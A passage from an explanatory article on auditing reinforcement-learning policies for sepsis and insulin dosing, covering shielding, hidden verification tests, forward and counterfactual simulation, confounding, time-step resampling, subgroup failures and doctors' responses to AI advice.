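Changing the reward can also make a policy look better without improving treatment. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* added a penalty for patients whose stroke symptoms worsened within 72 hours. The policy's estimated improvement over doctors rose from 0.0069 to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. When the study adjusted both parts of the reward for how sick patients were at the start, the improvement fell to 0.0025 and could be due to chance. A higher estimated value after repairing the reward is therefore poor evidence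 that the repair worked.

### Blocking doses when the policy is in use

A hospital can also check each recommendation against a rule and replace any dose that breaks it, a method called shielding. Gross used shielding while training the COOL-MC policy and notes that it remains largely unexplored in sepsis treatment.

A rule might prevent the vasopressor dose from falling while MAP is below 65 mmHg. If a patient is on 0.10 µg/kg/min and the policy recommends 0.04 because lactate has risen, the rule would keep the dose at 0.10. If MAP then rises to 66, the rule no longer applies and the dose could drop to 0.04 at once. The auditor should test the policy on simulated patients on both sides of the threshold and record how often the rule overrides it, because frequent overrides mean the underlying policy still needs repair.

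The audit should test the policy with the blocking rule, to see which doses would reach the doctor, and without it, to see what would happen if the rule received a missing or incorrect blood pressure. Any dose that replaces a blocked one also has to be safe. For example, replacing every blocked recommendation with no treatment would create scenario A in patients with low blood pressure.

### Why a retest needs new cases

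Festor and colleagues used the training records to retest the AI Clinician on the same four scenarios they had penalised. The result shows that the penalty changed the policy, but not that it made the policy safer in other situations. They acknowledge that many hazards fall outside the four scenarios, such as giving large volumes of fluid to patients with heart failure. They also left out AMLAS's data-management work and its tests of the system in use.

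The problem is greater if developers train the policy directly on the audit. They could, for instance, add a penalty of max(0, −Δ − ε) whenever a rise in lactate lowers the vasopressor dose by more than ε. This is a reasonable repair, but a policy trained on the 15 lactate levels in an audit should do well at those levels, and it may still respond wrongly when lactate rises gradually or when pH falls as well.

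Hawkins and colleagues recommend three separate sets of data. Developers train and tune the model on the first and use the second for internal tests. An independent team keeps the third set, used for verification, hidden from the developers, because developers can always find a model that handles a particular failed case without fixing the wider fault. The verification team should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and it should be more independent when a mistake would be more dangerous.

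AMLAS mainly concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to policies that make a series of decisions. They replaced AMLAS's three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The developers do not see the verification plan.

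Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of trials and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It met both requirements in the developers' tests, averaging 60.2% and 15.9 steps, and did about as well in 500 new random trials. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to an obstacle. The vehicle reached its goal in 57.6% of them and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. The success rate could have fallen below 60% by chance, since its 95% interval runs from about 51% to 64%, but the average time in unsafe zones was clearly above the limit. More random trials probably would not have revealed this, because few start so close to an obstacle.

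### A procedure for the retest

The auditor should set aside the hidden tests before the first audit, because developers may already have adapted the policy to any test they have seen. A practical procedure has six steps.

1. Divide the patients into separate groups for development and verification. Keep all records from the same person together, and include another hospital if possible.
2. Reserve some types of change as well as some patients. If developers test a sudden rise in lactate, the hidden tests could include a gradual rise, a rise with falling pH, and the same rise with different past doses.
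3. Let the developers repair the policy with the development tests, then fix the final version and the pass marks.
4. Have a separate team run the hidden tests once. If the policy fails and the developers learn the details, move those cases to the development set and create new ones for the next attempt.
5. Repeat every test that the original policy passed, and add tests for the faults the repair might cause.
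6. Compare the old and new doses for all recorded verification patients, and ask clinicians to review the largest changes without telling them which policy produced which dose.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that a faulty policy will pass by luck. If each faulty version has a 5% chance of passing and developers submit 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The auditor should therefore report every version submitted. Even if a test on 300 independent patients finds no wrong responses, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

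Suppose a policy lowers the vasopressor dose when a patient's lactate rises. The developers retrain it without past doses as an input and penalise it for lowering the dose when lactate rises. The auditor then compares the original and retrained versions.

| Test | Seen by developers? | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in lactate | Yes | 50% | 4% |
| Gradual rise in lactate | No | 48% | 31% |
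| MAP falls from 65 to 50 mmHg | No | 3% | 3% |
| Dose changes by more than 0.30 µg/kg/min in one step | No | 4% | 17% |
| Vasopressor for a recovered patient | No | 5% | 14% |

The hidden tests show that much of the fault remains when lactate rises gradually, and that sudden dose changes and overtreatment are now more common, although the developers' own test suggests that the repair almost eliminated the fault. The failure rate for blood pressure is still 3%. Among 1,000 patients, this could mean that the policy still fails for the same 30, or that the repair fixed those 30 cases and created faults in 30 others. The auditor should count new failures separately, because a repaired policy that harms a new group of patients is not ready for use, even if it fails less often overall.

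## Running the policy forward in a simulated patient

Altering a patient's lactate or MAP tests a single recommendation. In use, each dose changes the patient's state, which the policy must then respond to. Forward simulation reproduces this loop. The auditor gives the policy a starting patient, enters the recommended dose into a model of the patient, returns the predicted next state to the policy, and repeats the process over simulated hours or days. This can reveal cumulative or delayed harm that comparing two doses at one moment cannot.

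### Safe steps that add up to harm

Suppose a policy sets the vasopressor dose, in µg/kg/min, by the rule

dose = 0.02 × (75 − MAP),

and gives nothing when MAP is 75 mmHg or higher. It passes any test of direction, because a lower MAP never brings a lower dose. Suppose also that a certain patient responds to each dose as follows:

next MAP = 55 + 100 × dose.

A steady dose of 0.12 would hold this patient at 67 mmHg. The policy does something else.

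| Time | MAP | Recommended dose | Next MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 65 | 0.20 | 75 |
| 4 hours | 75 | 0 | 55 |
| 8 hours | 55 | 0.40 | 95 |
| 12 hours | 95 | 0 | 55 |
| 16 hours | 55 | 0.40 | 95 |

In every row, the dose changes in the right direction when the auditor raises or lowers MAP, and none of Festor and colleagues' hazard scenarios occurs. Yet the patient's MAP swings between 55 and 95 for as long as the policy sets the dose. Tests on recorded patients could also miss these swings, because they appear only when MAP responds to the policy's own doses. If the doctors had kept MAP between 65 and 70, the policy would recommend doses between 0.10 and 0.20 at every recorded step, which looks steady.

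Fluid causes harm more slowly. A policy might give 500 mL at every four-hour step when MAP is below 65, to a patient in whom each dose helps for only an hour or two before the fluid leaks into the tissues. If MAP is low at every step, the patient receives 6 litres over 48 hours. With a urine output of 100 mL per step, 4.8 litres remain in the body. Each dose is easy to defend on its own, and a policy that doesn't receive the cumulative fluid balance can't distinguish the twelfth dose from the first.

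The auditor should score the whole simulated run. Useful measures include the hours spent with mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, the final fluid balance, the largest change in dose and the number of times the dose reverses direction. The auditor can run the clinicians' usual treatment through the same simulator for comparison.

### Equations, tables and learned models

The one-line patient above is a very crude physiological simulator. The UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes is much more detailed. Its equations track glucose and insulin through the body, and each virtual patient has their own insulin sensitivity, glycogen stores and rate of stomach emptying. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin delivery. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and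 Harris, 2026) uses it for a trial described below.

The accuracy of this type of simulator depends on its equations and on the values chosen for each virtual patient. If both are sound, the simulator can predict the effect of a dose that no doctor ever gave, which audits often require. Sepsis is harder to model with equations than diabetes because the patient's blood vessels, heart and kidneys can all change within hours.

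A transition table lists how likely each treatment is to move a patient from one group to another, and it needs no equations. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) built its table by counting observed transitions, as the AI Clinician's team had done. Gross later used that table to test the COOL-MC policy.

Counts for rare treatments are unreliable, so Choudhary and colleagues raised the AI Clinician's minimum from 5 occurrences to 20. Estimates from 20 occurrences are still imprecise. If 2 of 20 patients moved to a certain group, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 1% to 32%. When a treatment falls below the minimum in a group, the table uses the average result of that group's more common treatments.

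This makes the benchmark convenient for comparing algorithms but weak for finding dangerous doses. If a policy stops a vasopressor in a group where doctors almost never did, the simulated patient responds as if someone had picked one of the usual treatments at random, so a reckless choice looks average. The table can still rank treatments that doctors commonly used. Choosing every treatment at random gives 78% survival, the same as the clinicians' policy, while the best possible policy reaches 88%.

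Replaying the clinicians' policy is a good first check on any simulator. In ICU-Sepsis, the replay gives 78% survival, close to the 77% in the records, but the average stay is only 9.2 steps (37 hours) instead of 13.3 (53 hours). The shorter stay leaves less time for fluid to accumulate.

The remaining option is to train a model, usually a neural network, to predict the patient's next state from the current state and treatment. It can handle continuous measurements and windows of several steps, so it suits policies such as MedDT and HCT-RL better than a table does. However, it learns from recorded timelines, and *Medical world models* points out that these mix the disease with coding practice, access to care and how closely staff monitored the patient. Errors also compound, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being right,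 all 18 steps of a 72-hour run will be right only about 40% of the time.

### When the simulator shares the policy's mistake

Tables and learned models have a further weakness if they come from the same records as the policy. For example, 100 hypothetical patients might have identical records, with the same MAP and lactate, while half look well at the bedside and half look ill. Doctors mostly give the vasopressor to those who look ill.

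| | Vasopressor | No vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Looked well | 10 patients, 95% survive | 40 patients, 85% survive |
| Looked ill | 40 patients, 60% survive | 10 patients, 50% survive |
| All, as the records show them | 67% survive | 78% survive |

The drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in both groups. The records don't include how the patients looked, so the drug appears to lower survival by 11 points. A policy trained on these records will withhold the drug, and a simulator trained on the same records will predict better survival without it, so the policy will pass the audit.

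Checking the simulator against new records from the same hospital won't reveal the problem, because those records will show the predicted survival rates of 67% and 78% as long as the same doctors keep choosing the treatment. Adding more patients would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct them. A better check is to simulate a randomised trial that the simulator has not learned from. For example, a sepsis simulator that predicts a large survival benefit from a MAP target of 80–85 instead of 65–70 contradicts the SEPSISPAM trial, and the auditor should not trust it to judge vasopressor doses.

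Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, deliberately created a case of this kind. They wrote a simple sepsis simulator with four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and three treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation). Patients went home once all four signs were normal and all treatment had stopped, and died if three signs were abnormal at once. One in five patients had diabetes, which made glucose fluctuate more.

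The simulated doctors knew everything about each patient and treated nearly optimally, except that they chose a treatment at random 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 of their patients, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and used the remaining variables to build a transition table and learn a policy. The policy scored higher than the doctors under both importance weighting and simulation with the table. But when Oberst and Sontag ran it on new patients in the original simulator, it did much worse than the doctors.

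### Replaying a recorded patient with different treatment

An ordinary simulation starts a new patient from the same state and draws new luck at every step. A counterfactual trajectory keeps the luck of the recorded patient. It estimates what would have happened to that person under other treatment, which is the harder of the two meanings of "counterfactual" in this field. The calculation has three steps:

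1. Infer the hidden noise, meaning everything outside the model that affected the patient, from what happened.
2. Replace the treatment with the policy's choice.
3. Predict the next state again with the same noise.

With a continuous variable, this can be simple arithmetic. If the earlier simulated patient has a noise term u, so that next MAP = 55 + 100 × dose + u, then the recorded dose of 0.10 and next MAP of 60 imply that u was −5. At a dose of 0.20, this patient would have reached 55 + 20 − 5 = 70 mmHg, whereas a new patient with u = 0 would reach 75. The auditor then moves to the next step, starting from a MAP of 70 and using the noise inferred from that step of the record. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, use this approach on intensive-care records to find a few treatment changes that would have improved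 a patient's outcome the most. They state that it assumes no hidden confounders.

When the next state is one of several categories, many noise values fit what happened, so the auditor has to sample them. Oberst and Sontag use the Gumbel-max method. Each possible outcome j has a probability pⱼ and a random number gⱼ, and the outcome that occurs is the one with the largest

log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

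and uⱼ is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. This reproduces the probabilities exactly.

Suppose treatment A makes patients worse 50% of the time, leaves them unchanged 30% of the time and makes them better 20% of the time. For treatment B, the figures are 20%, 30% and 50%. A patient received A and got worse. One draw of the noise might look like this.

| | Worse | Unchanged | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
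| Noise g | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| log p + g under A | −0.29 | −1.10 | −1.31 |
| log p + g under B | −1.21 | −1.10 | −0.39 |

"Worse" has the largest total under A, which matches the record, so the auditor keeps the draw. The auditor would discard a draw that gave any other outcome under A. Under B, with the same noise, the patient gets better. If the noise for "worse" had been 2.0, the patient would have got worse under B as well. Over many accepted draws, the patient gets better under B 46% of the time, stays unchanged 14% of the time and gets worse 40% of the time. A new patient would get worse under B only 20% of the time. The recorded patient does less well because the accepted draws tend to have noise that favours "worse", and the same noise is used under B.

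#### Choosing which charts to review

Oberst and Sontag generated five counterfactual trajectories for each of their 1,000 patients and compared the most common outcome with the observed one. In 10% of cases, the patient had died but the model predicted survival under the learned policy. They suggest that clinicians review the charts of such patients.

In one of these charts, the policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet all five counterfactual trajectories ended in discharge. The transition table had no glucose variable, so in it, stopping treatment usually led to discharge once the other three signs were normal. A clinician with the full chart would see the error at once.

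The counterfactual trajectories did not correct the overall estimate, which was just as optimistic as in ordinary simulation with the same table. This is expected, because the two methods should give the same result when averaged over patients. The trajectories do identify a few patients for whom the simulator predicts a dramatic benefit, and a reviewer can check those predictions against information that was not available to the simulator. The reviewer should also check patients who survived but die in the simulation.

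### Why records can't settle the answer

The Gumbel-max method is one of many that fit the same data. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decides the outcome in the example above. Under A, patients get worse when the number is below 0.5. Under B, half the numbers must lead to "better", but we can't tell from the records which half. If it is the lower half, everyone who got worse under A would have got better under B, and if it is the upper half, none of them would. Both versions predict the same results for every group of patients, and even a perfect randomised trial couldn't distinguish them, because no patient receives both treatments at the same moment.

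Continuous models can have the same problem. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez note that when several noise variables act together, two models can fit unlimited data equally well and still give different counterfactuals. They avoid this in their experiments by also assuming that each patient variable has its own noise term.

Oberst and Sontag chose the Gumbel-max method partly because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. This means a different outcome can replace the recorded one only if the new treatment multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's. The condition seems reasonable, but it can't be tested with data.

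*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the range of answers instead of picking one. It keeps counterfactual stability and adds monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the outcome that occurred must be at least as likely for this patient under the new treatment as for a new patient given that treatment, and a possible outcome that didn't occur must be no more likely. Applying the paper's formulas to the patient who got worse under A gives these probabilities under B.

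| Outcome under B | New patient | Gumbel-max | Range from data alone | Range with both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 50% | 46% | 0–100% | 30–50% |
| Unchanged | 30% | 14% | 0–60% | 10–30% |
| Worse | 20% | 40% | 0–40% | 20–40% |

The Gumbel-max answer lies inside the range, but its precision comes from the method. In a version of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, the ranges were narrower, averaging 14 percentage points wide with or without the two assumptions.

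#### Bounds that also allow for limited data

These formulas treat the probabilities as known, but in practice they are estimated from a limited number of patients. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) extends the formulas to cover both this uncertainty and uncertainty about the causal model. The method puts a confidence interval around every transition probability, then finds the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all values in those intervals and all causal models that meet the two assumptions. If each probability in the example came from 100 patients, with a 95% interval, the range for the chance of "better" under B would widen from 30–50% to 0–60%.

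In one of their tests, a simple navigation task, more data narrowed the bounds only up to a point. The policy's true value was 333. The average bounds were 183 to 398 with 10,000 recorded paths, 241 to 389 with a million, and 249 to 387 with exact probabilities. Almost all the width remaining at a million paths therefore comes from not knowing the causal model, and more records can't reduce that part.

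The 2026 method also finds the fewest treatment changes that would guarantee a chosen average outcome, even in the worst case the bounds allow. This could direct a clinician to one or two decisions in a long chart. For one simulated sepsis patient who did very badly, deaths fell and recoveries rose as the method was allowed to change more treatments. The team compared this approach with Gumbel-max on other tasks, where Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed. They left out sepsis because the Gumbel-max calculation took too long.

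The method is still some way from hospital use. The sepsis patients were synthetic, and the main experiments learned from 100,000 simulated paths, about six times the number of patients used to build ICU-Sepsis. Lally and colleagues leave hidden confounding to future work. If doctors responded to something missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looked, the true value could lie outside the bounds. An auditor can still use the bounds to decide which flagged cases to review first. A predicted survival of 60–80% for a patient who died would justify a clinician's review, while a range of 5–95% gives no reason to choose that chart over any other.

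### A simulated trial of time steps

Frost and colleagues used insulin treatment to test how averaging records into regular time steps, usually four hours long, affects a policy. They reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning and found that 43 had resampled their data this way. Of the 50, only three had tested a policy prospectively in people and two in a simulator. The other 45 relied on past records alone.

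They first measured the distortion in the real records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. When staff raised the insulin because glucose was high, they typically did so within 14 minutes. Suppose glucose rises at 10:10 and a nurse increases the insulin at 10:24. The recommended way to divide records into regular time steps pairs each dose with measurements from the previous step, so the increase appears to respond to the earlier, normal glucose, and the high reading appears to follow the increase. This reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs of high readings and insulin increases, and became more common with longer steps.

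The simulated trial used 30 virtual patients with diabetes, 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. A separately trained policy acted as the clinician and made a decision at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. Frost and colleagues recorded 10 million steps of its treatment and prepared the data in four ways. They trained policies with imitation and two offline reinforcement learning methods, 50 times for each combination of method and data preparation, and ran every policy on the test patients for up to 48 simulated hours. They estimated the value of the reinforcement learning policies from the records with fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

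| Training data | Result in the simulator | FQE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Clearly better than the simulated clinician with both reinforcement learning methods | Reasonably accurate |
| A decision every 10 minutes | Modestly better with one method, no better with the others | Reasonably accurate |
| 2-hour averages | No better than the clinician | Far too high |
| 4-hour averages | Worse than the clinician with all three methods | Far too high |

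Policies trained on four-hour averages scored up to 60% lower than those trained on the original timing. On the averaged data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's for policies that at best matched the clinician. FQE overestimated these returns because it used the same distorted records as the policies. A transition table built from those records would have the same fault. The diabetes simulator could reveal the error because its equations did not depend on the averaging.

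FQE's accuracy on the original timing may not carry over to hospitals. The simulated clinician chose doses from the same measurements that went into the records, so unrecorded reasons for treatment could not bias the estimate. The trial may also exaggerate the harm from averaging. Its decisions came about once an hour, so each four-hour step combined three or four of them. Their timing was also random, whereas real staff return sooner to a patient who is getting worse.

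A high estimated value from records in four-hour steps is not enough to justify a trial in patients. Before any trial, the auditor should run the policy in a simulator that advances in steps of minutes, with decisions at irregular times. ICU-Sepsis can't provide this test because its simulated patients change only once every four hours.

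## When a passed audit misleads

A policy can still harm patients after passing an audit that has sound scores, hidden test cases and an independent simulator. The table lists six conditions that lead to a misleading pass, each with a sign the auditor can look for and a check that reduces the risk.

| Condition | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Altered patients are unlike anyone in the records | More passes outside the data support than inside it | Compare them with real patients who have the altered value |
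| Auditor and policy share a mistaken belief | The test and the policy's training have the same source | Take some expectations from evidence the developers did not use |
| The tests cover few kinds of change | Joint changes have effects that single changes don't predict | Screen pairs of variables, timings and past doses |
| The hospital uses a different version | Doses differ for a stored set of patients | Repeat the audit on the installed system |
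| The average hides a group | Few test patients from that group | Set a minimum number of patients per group |
| Doctors use the policy badly | They override good and bad advice equally often | Test doctors and policy together |

### Altered patients unlike anyone in the records

Where training data are scarce, a policy's response depends largely on chance. A policy that keeps raising the dose at a lactate of 12 mmol/L passes the audit, but another training run might have given the opposite result.

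Such passes can also hide failures among ordinary patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 altered patients lie outside the data support and 99% of them pass, while only 70% of the 100 inside it do. The overall pass rate is 96%, and the 30% failure rate inside the support shows up only if the two groups are reported separately.

A further check compares the altered patients with real patients who already have the altered value. Suppose that raising lactate from 2 to 8 mmol/L raises the recommended noradrenaline dose from 0.10 to 0.12 µg/kg/min, but the policy recommends an average of only 0.07 for 40 recorded patients with a lactate near 8 and a similar age, mean arterial pressure and dose history. The real patients may have something else that lowers the recommended dose, such as a low pH, that the altered patients lacked.

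Even inside the data support, the records may contain little information about which dose is better. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, trained 81 models on 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU to predict how much three severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Models that received the doses given during those hours predicted about as well as models that didn't. Replacing the true doses with zeros or with randomly shuffled doses changed the typical error by no more than 0.1 standard deviations.

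A separate set of models could not predict doctors' doses well from the patient's condition, which shows that the doses did vary. Park and colleagues suggest that the variation was too small, or of the wrong kind, to produce measurable differences in outcome. They accept that their models may instead have failed to use the doses. An auditor can repeat the experiment on a policy's own training records. If knowing the doses doesn't improve predictions of outcome, the policy may adjust the dose in the right direction but with little evidence for the size of the adjustment.

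### A belief that the auditor and the policy share

A policy built to follow a guideline will pass a test written from that guideline, whether or not patients benefit. The OPTPRESS trial tested the hypothesis that older patients in septic shock do better at a MAP of 80–85 mmHg, but more patients died with that target than with the lower one. Suppose developers had built a policy on this hypothesis and the auditor shared their belief. The policy would pass every time, because the auditor would expect more vasopressor when MAP falls from 82 to 72 mmHg and the policy would give it.

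Passing the audit gives no information about benefit, because the policy would have passed whether or not the belief was right. An auditor who gave the belief a 60% chance of being right before the audit should still give it 60% afterwards.

A policy and its audit can also share assumptions that are harder to spot. Ren and Liao designed both HCT-RL and the audit it passed, and both the policy and the audit favour more treatment for sicker patients. HCT-RL's training gives extra weight to steps with active treatment. A policy passes the lactate and blood-pressure tests by raising the dose and the creatinine test by keeping it steady, so one that gave every patient too much could pass all three.

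Agreement between a learned policy and a guideline can also look like independent confirmation when it isn't. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning on hospital records to decide when to add vasopressin in septic shock. CHEST Physician reports that starting it earlier than usual lowered the odds of death in hospital by 19%. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor, told the magazine that guidelines already favour an earlier start, and that the study doesn't show reinforcement learning makes such decisions better than clinicians do. If hospitals that follow guidelines closely also give better care in other ways, the effects of that care could look like effects of vasopressin in an analysis of their records.

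To find beliefs shared with the developers, the auditor lists the sources of the audit's expectations and the sources of the rewards, penalties and rules used to train the policy. Where the two lists overlap, a pass shows only that the policy does what the developers intended. The auditor can then add expectations from trials the developers didn't use and include tests for overtreatment. If everyone involved holds the same mistaken belief, only a trial in patients is likely to expose it.

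### Too few kinds of change

A policy might raise the vasopressor dose when MAP falls and when lactate rises, yet cut it when both happen in a patient over 80, because many such patients in the records received comfort care. Tests that change one variable in younger patients would all pass. Testing every combination isn't possible. Ren and Liao's policies, for example, receive 44 variables at six time steps, and their lactate test uses 15 levels. The table counts the combinations as if every variable could take 15 levels.

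| What the auditor varies | Altered copies of one patient |
|---|---|
| One variable, constant over time | 44 × 15 = 660 |
| Two variables, constant over time | 946 × 15² = 212,850 |
| Three variables, constant over time | 13,244 × 15³ ≈ 45 million |
| One variable, with its own level at each step | 44 × 15⁶ ≈ 501 million |
| All 44 variables, constant over time | 15⁴⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁵¹ |

Ren and Liao's three tests use 36 copies. Many of the combinations in the table are impossible, and a computer can test the smaller sets quickly. Clinicians' time is the tighter limit. If stating each expectation takes two minutes, one clinician would need about 32 hours to cover all 946 pairs of variables and about 440 hours to cover all 13,244 triples.

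The auditor can reduce this work by looking for interactions before asking anyone what to expect. For two changes, the interaction is

I = Δ(both) − Δ(first alone) − Δ(second alone).

If lowering mean arterial pressure (MAP) raises the dose by 0.06 µg/kg/min, raising lactate raises it by 0.01, and doing both lowers it by 0.02, then the interaction I, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, is −0.09. Testing one abnormal level for each of 44 variables takes 44 single changes and 946 joint changes per patient. Clinicians then review only the pairs with the largest interactions. If I is near zero for most pairs, that is some reassurance that the single-variable tests didn't miss much, though it doesn't rule out interactions among three variables.

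Running each single-variable test on thousands of recorded patients also helps, because the other 43 variables then appear in many realistic combinations. Lowering MAP in every recorded patient over 80 with a high lactate would expose the fault in the example above, if the auditor looks at individual responses.

Timing and cumulative dose need their own tests. Besides comparing sudden and gradual changes, the auditor can give the policy two copies of a patient that are identical except that one has already received 2 litres of fluid and the other 10. The policy should not recommend more fluid for the patient who has received 10 litres. If the policy's inputs include neither past doses nor fluid balance, the auditor needs to use forward simulation instead.

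### A different version in use

An audit result applies to one trained policy and one way of preparing its data. Developers may later retrain the policy on newer records, or a hospital may connect it to a laboratory system that reports lactate in mg/dL. A lactate of 2 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, so without a conversion a nearly normal patient would look close to death.

In 2020, Lu and colleagues showed how much seemingly minor design choices can change a sepsis policy. Their baseline policy used one-hour steps, a short-term reward and an LSTM to summarise the patient's history, including past doses. They then varied one choice at a time.

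| Version | Time points with a vasopressor |
|---|---|
| Doctors, one-hour steps | 16% |
| Baseline policy | 60% |
| Baseline with other random seeds | 52–73% |
| GRU, a similar network, instead of the LSTM | 77% |
| Four-hour steps | 71% (doctors: 26%) |
| Past doses withheld | 100% |

The recommended doses also depended on the reward. The baseline reward was the hour-to-hour change in the predicted risk of death within 30 days. When Lu and colleagues instead rewarded long-term survival and final organ function, the policies recommended high fluid doses more often. One version recommended the maximum dose 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the baseline. Policies trained with long-term rewards also varied more between random seeds.

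The effect of withholding past doses is the most relevant to Ren and Liao's audit, because HCT-RL's inputs don't include them. Lu and colleagues argue that treatment can do cumulative harm, such as fluid on the lungs, and that doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot. A policy that can't take this into account will overestimate the benefit of heavy treatment. HCT-RL also learns by imitating doctors, which may keep its doses down, but none of its published tests would reveal whether it recommended vasopressors at every step.

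In more recent work, Sun and Tang found that the effect of step size on performance depended on the rest of the training setup. Frost and colleagues describe a mismatch that appears only when a policy is in use. If the policy learned from records with a decision every ten minutes and the nurse returns after two hours, a dose meant to be brief continues for much longer. Of the 50 studies they reviewed, only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

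An unchanged policy may be used on different patients. Ren and Liao cite *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka and colleagues, 2025) as evidence of difficulties when policies trained in intensive care enter new settings. An emergency patient may have one set of blood results and no earlier doses, so a policy that expects 24 hours of history would receive mostly filled-in values. Hospitals of the same kind also differ. When Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues moved a sepsis early-warning score between continents, they found septic shock in 31.3% of sepsis cases in Utrecht and 23.3% in MIMIC-III. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, adds that changes in medical practice over time can make such tools less accurate.

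To detect a changed version, the auditor stores the raw records of perhaps 500 patients with the doses the audited policy recommended. The hospital runs its installed system on the same records, and any difference larger than rounding needs an explanation. This comparison would catch the lactate error if the records go through the hospital's own laboratory connection, but it wouldn't catch a change in the patients. The auditor therefore also repeats the audit on local patients, then lets the policy run for a time without showing doctors its recommendations. Lu and colleagues also suggest looking for situations where many versions of a policy agree and having experts assess those recommendations separately.

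### Groups hidden in the average

A policy's average response can be correct even when one group of patients gets the wrong treatment, and dividing patients by severity may not reveal the error. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that compares each patient with similar past patients and recommends whichever of 12 treatments has the lowest estimated mortality. They used importance weighting to estimate the system's value relative to the doctors' decisions in 6,928 MIMIC-IV patients.

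| Patients | System's value minus doctors' value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Reasonable treatments vary widely | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Several organ systems abnormal | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| High SOFA score | +2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

The system was not clearly worse than doctors in either of the two complex groups, since both intervals include zero. But its advantage was significantly smaller there than in other patients. Its advantage did not shrink in patients with high SOFA scores, so an auditor who checked only by severity would have missed the problem.

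#### Unequal end-of-life decisions

Race may matter because a policy can learn from decisions to withdraw treatment. Ren and Liao suggest that if comfort care is more common in underserved groups, a policy that copies it would undertreat those groups. For Black patients in the United States, the evidence suggests the opposite pattern of care. *Evaluation of Racial Disparities in Hospice Use and End-of-Life Treatment Intensity* found that in their last six months, Black people received less hospice care than White people but had more hospital stays and more intensive treatment, even after adjustment for cause of death and other characteristics. *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness* also states that more intensive care at the end of life and more deaths in hospital are well documented among Black patients.

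A learned policy could still harm Black patients in another way. In an invented set of records, doctors give high-lactate patients 0.30 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline under full treatment and none under comfort care. Comfort care applies to 30% of White patients and 15% of Black patients, and 80% of the patients are White. A policy that imitates the average dose and can tell the groups apart, directly or through related variables, will recommend 0.21 for White patients and 0.255 for Black patients. If it can't tell them apart, it will recommend about 0.22 for everyone. Black patients then get 27% less than the full dose, when a policy based on their own records would give them only 15% less. Most of them wanted or received full treatment, but the policy lowers their dose because other patients received comfort care.

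The two studies cover hospice and hospital care in general, so they can't show how often doctors stopped vasopressors in a particular intensive-care unit. The auditor should count comfort-care orders by group in the training records before predicting who is at risk.

Small groups also need enough test patients. If an audit includes 15 patients from a group and finds no wrong responses, the true failure rate in that group could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same confidence takes 59 independent patients without a failure. If the hospital doesn't have that many, the auditor should report the group as untested.

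### Doctors and the policy together

An audit tests only the policy, but the doctor chooses the patient's dose after seeing the policy's advice. A sound policy can do harm if doctors follow its rare mistakes, and it does no good if they reject its best recommendations.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, studied this in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher who played the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and noradrenaline before and after seeing a recommendation. The doctors believed the recommendations came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. Four were safe, and the other two were unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses.

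Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Eye-tracking, which worked for half the doctors, showed that they looked longer at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't spend more time on the explanations or go back to the chart or monitor more often. Two junior doctors switched from stopping unsafe advice to accepting it when the nurse argued against their decision.

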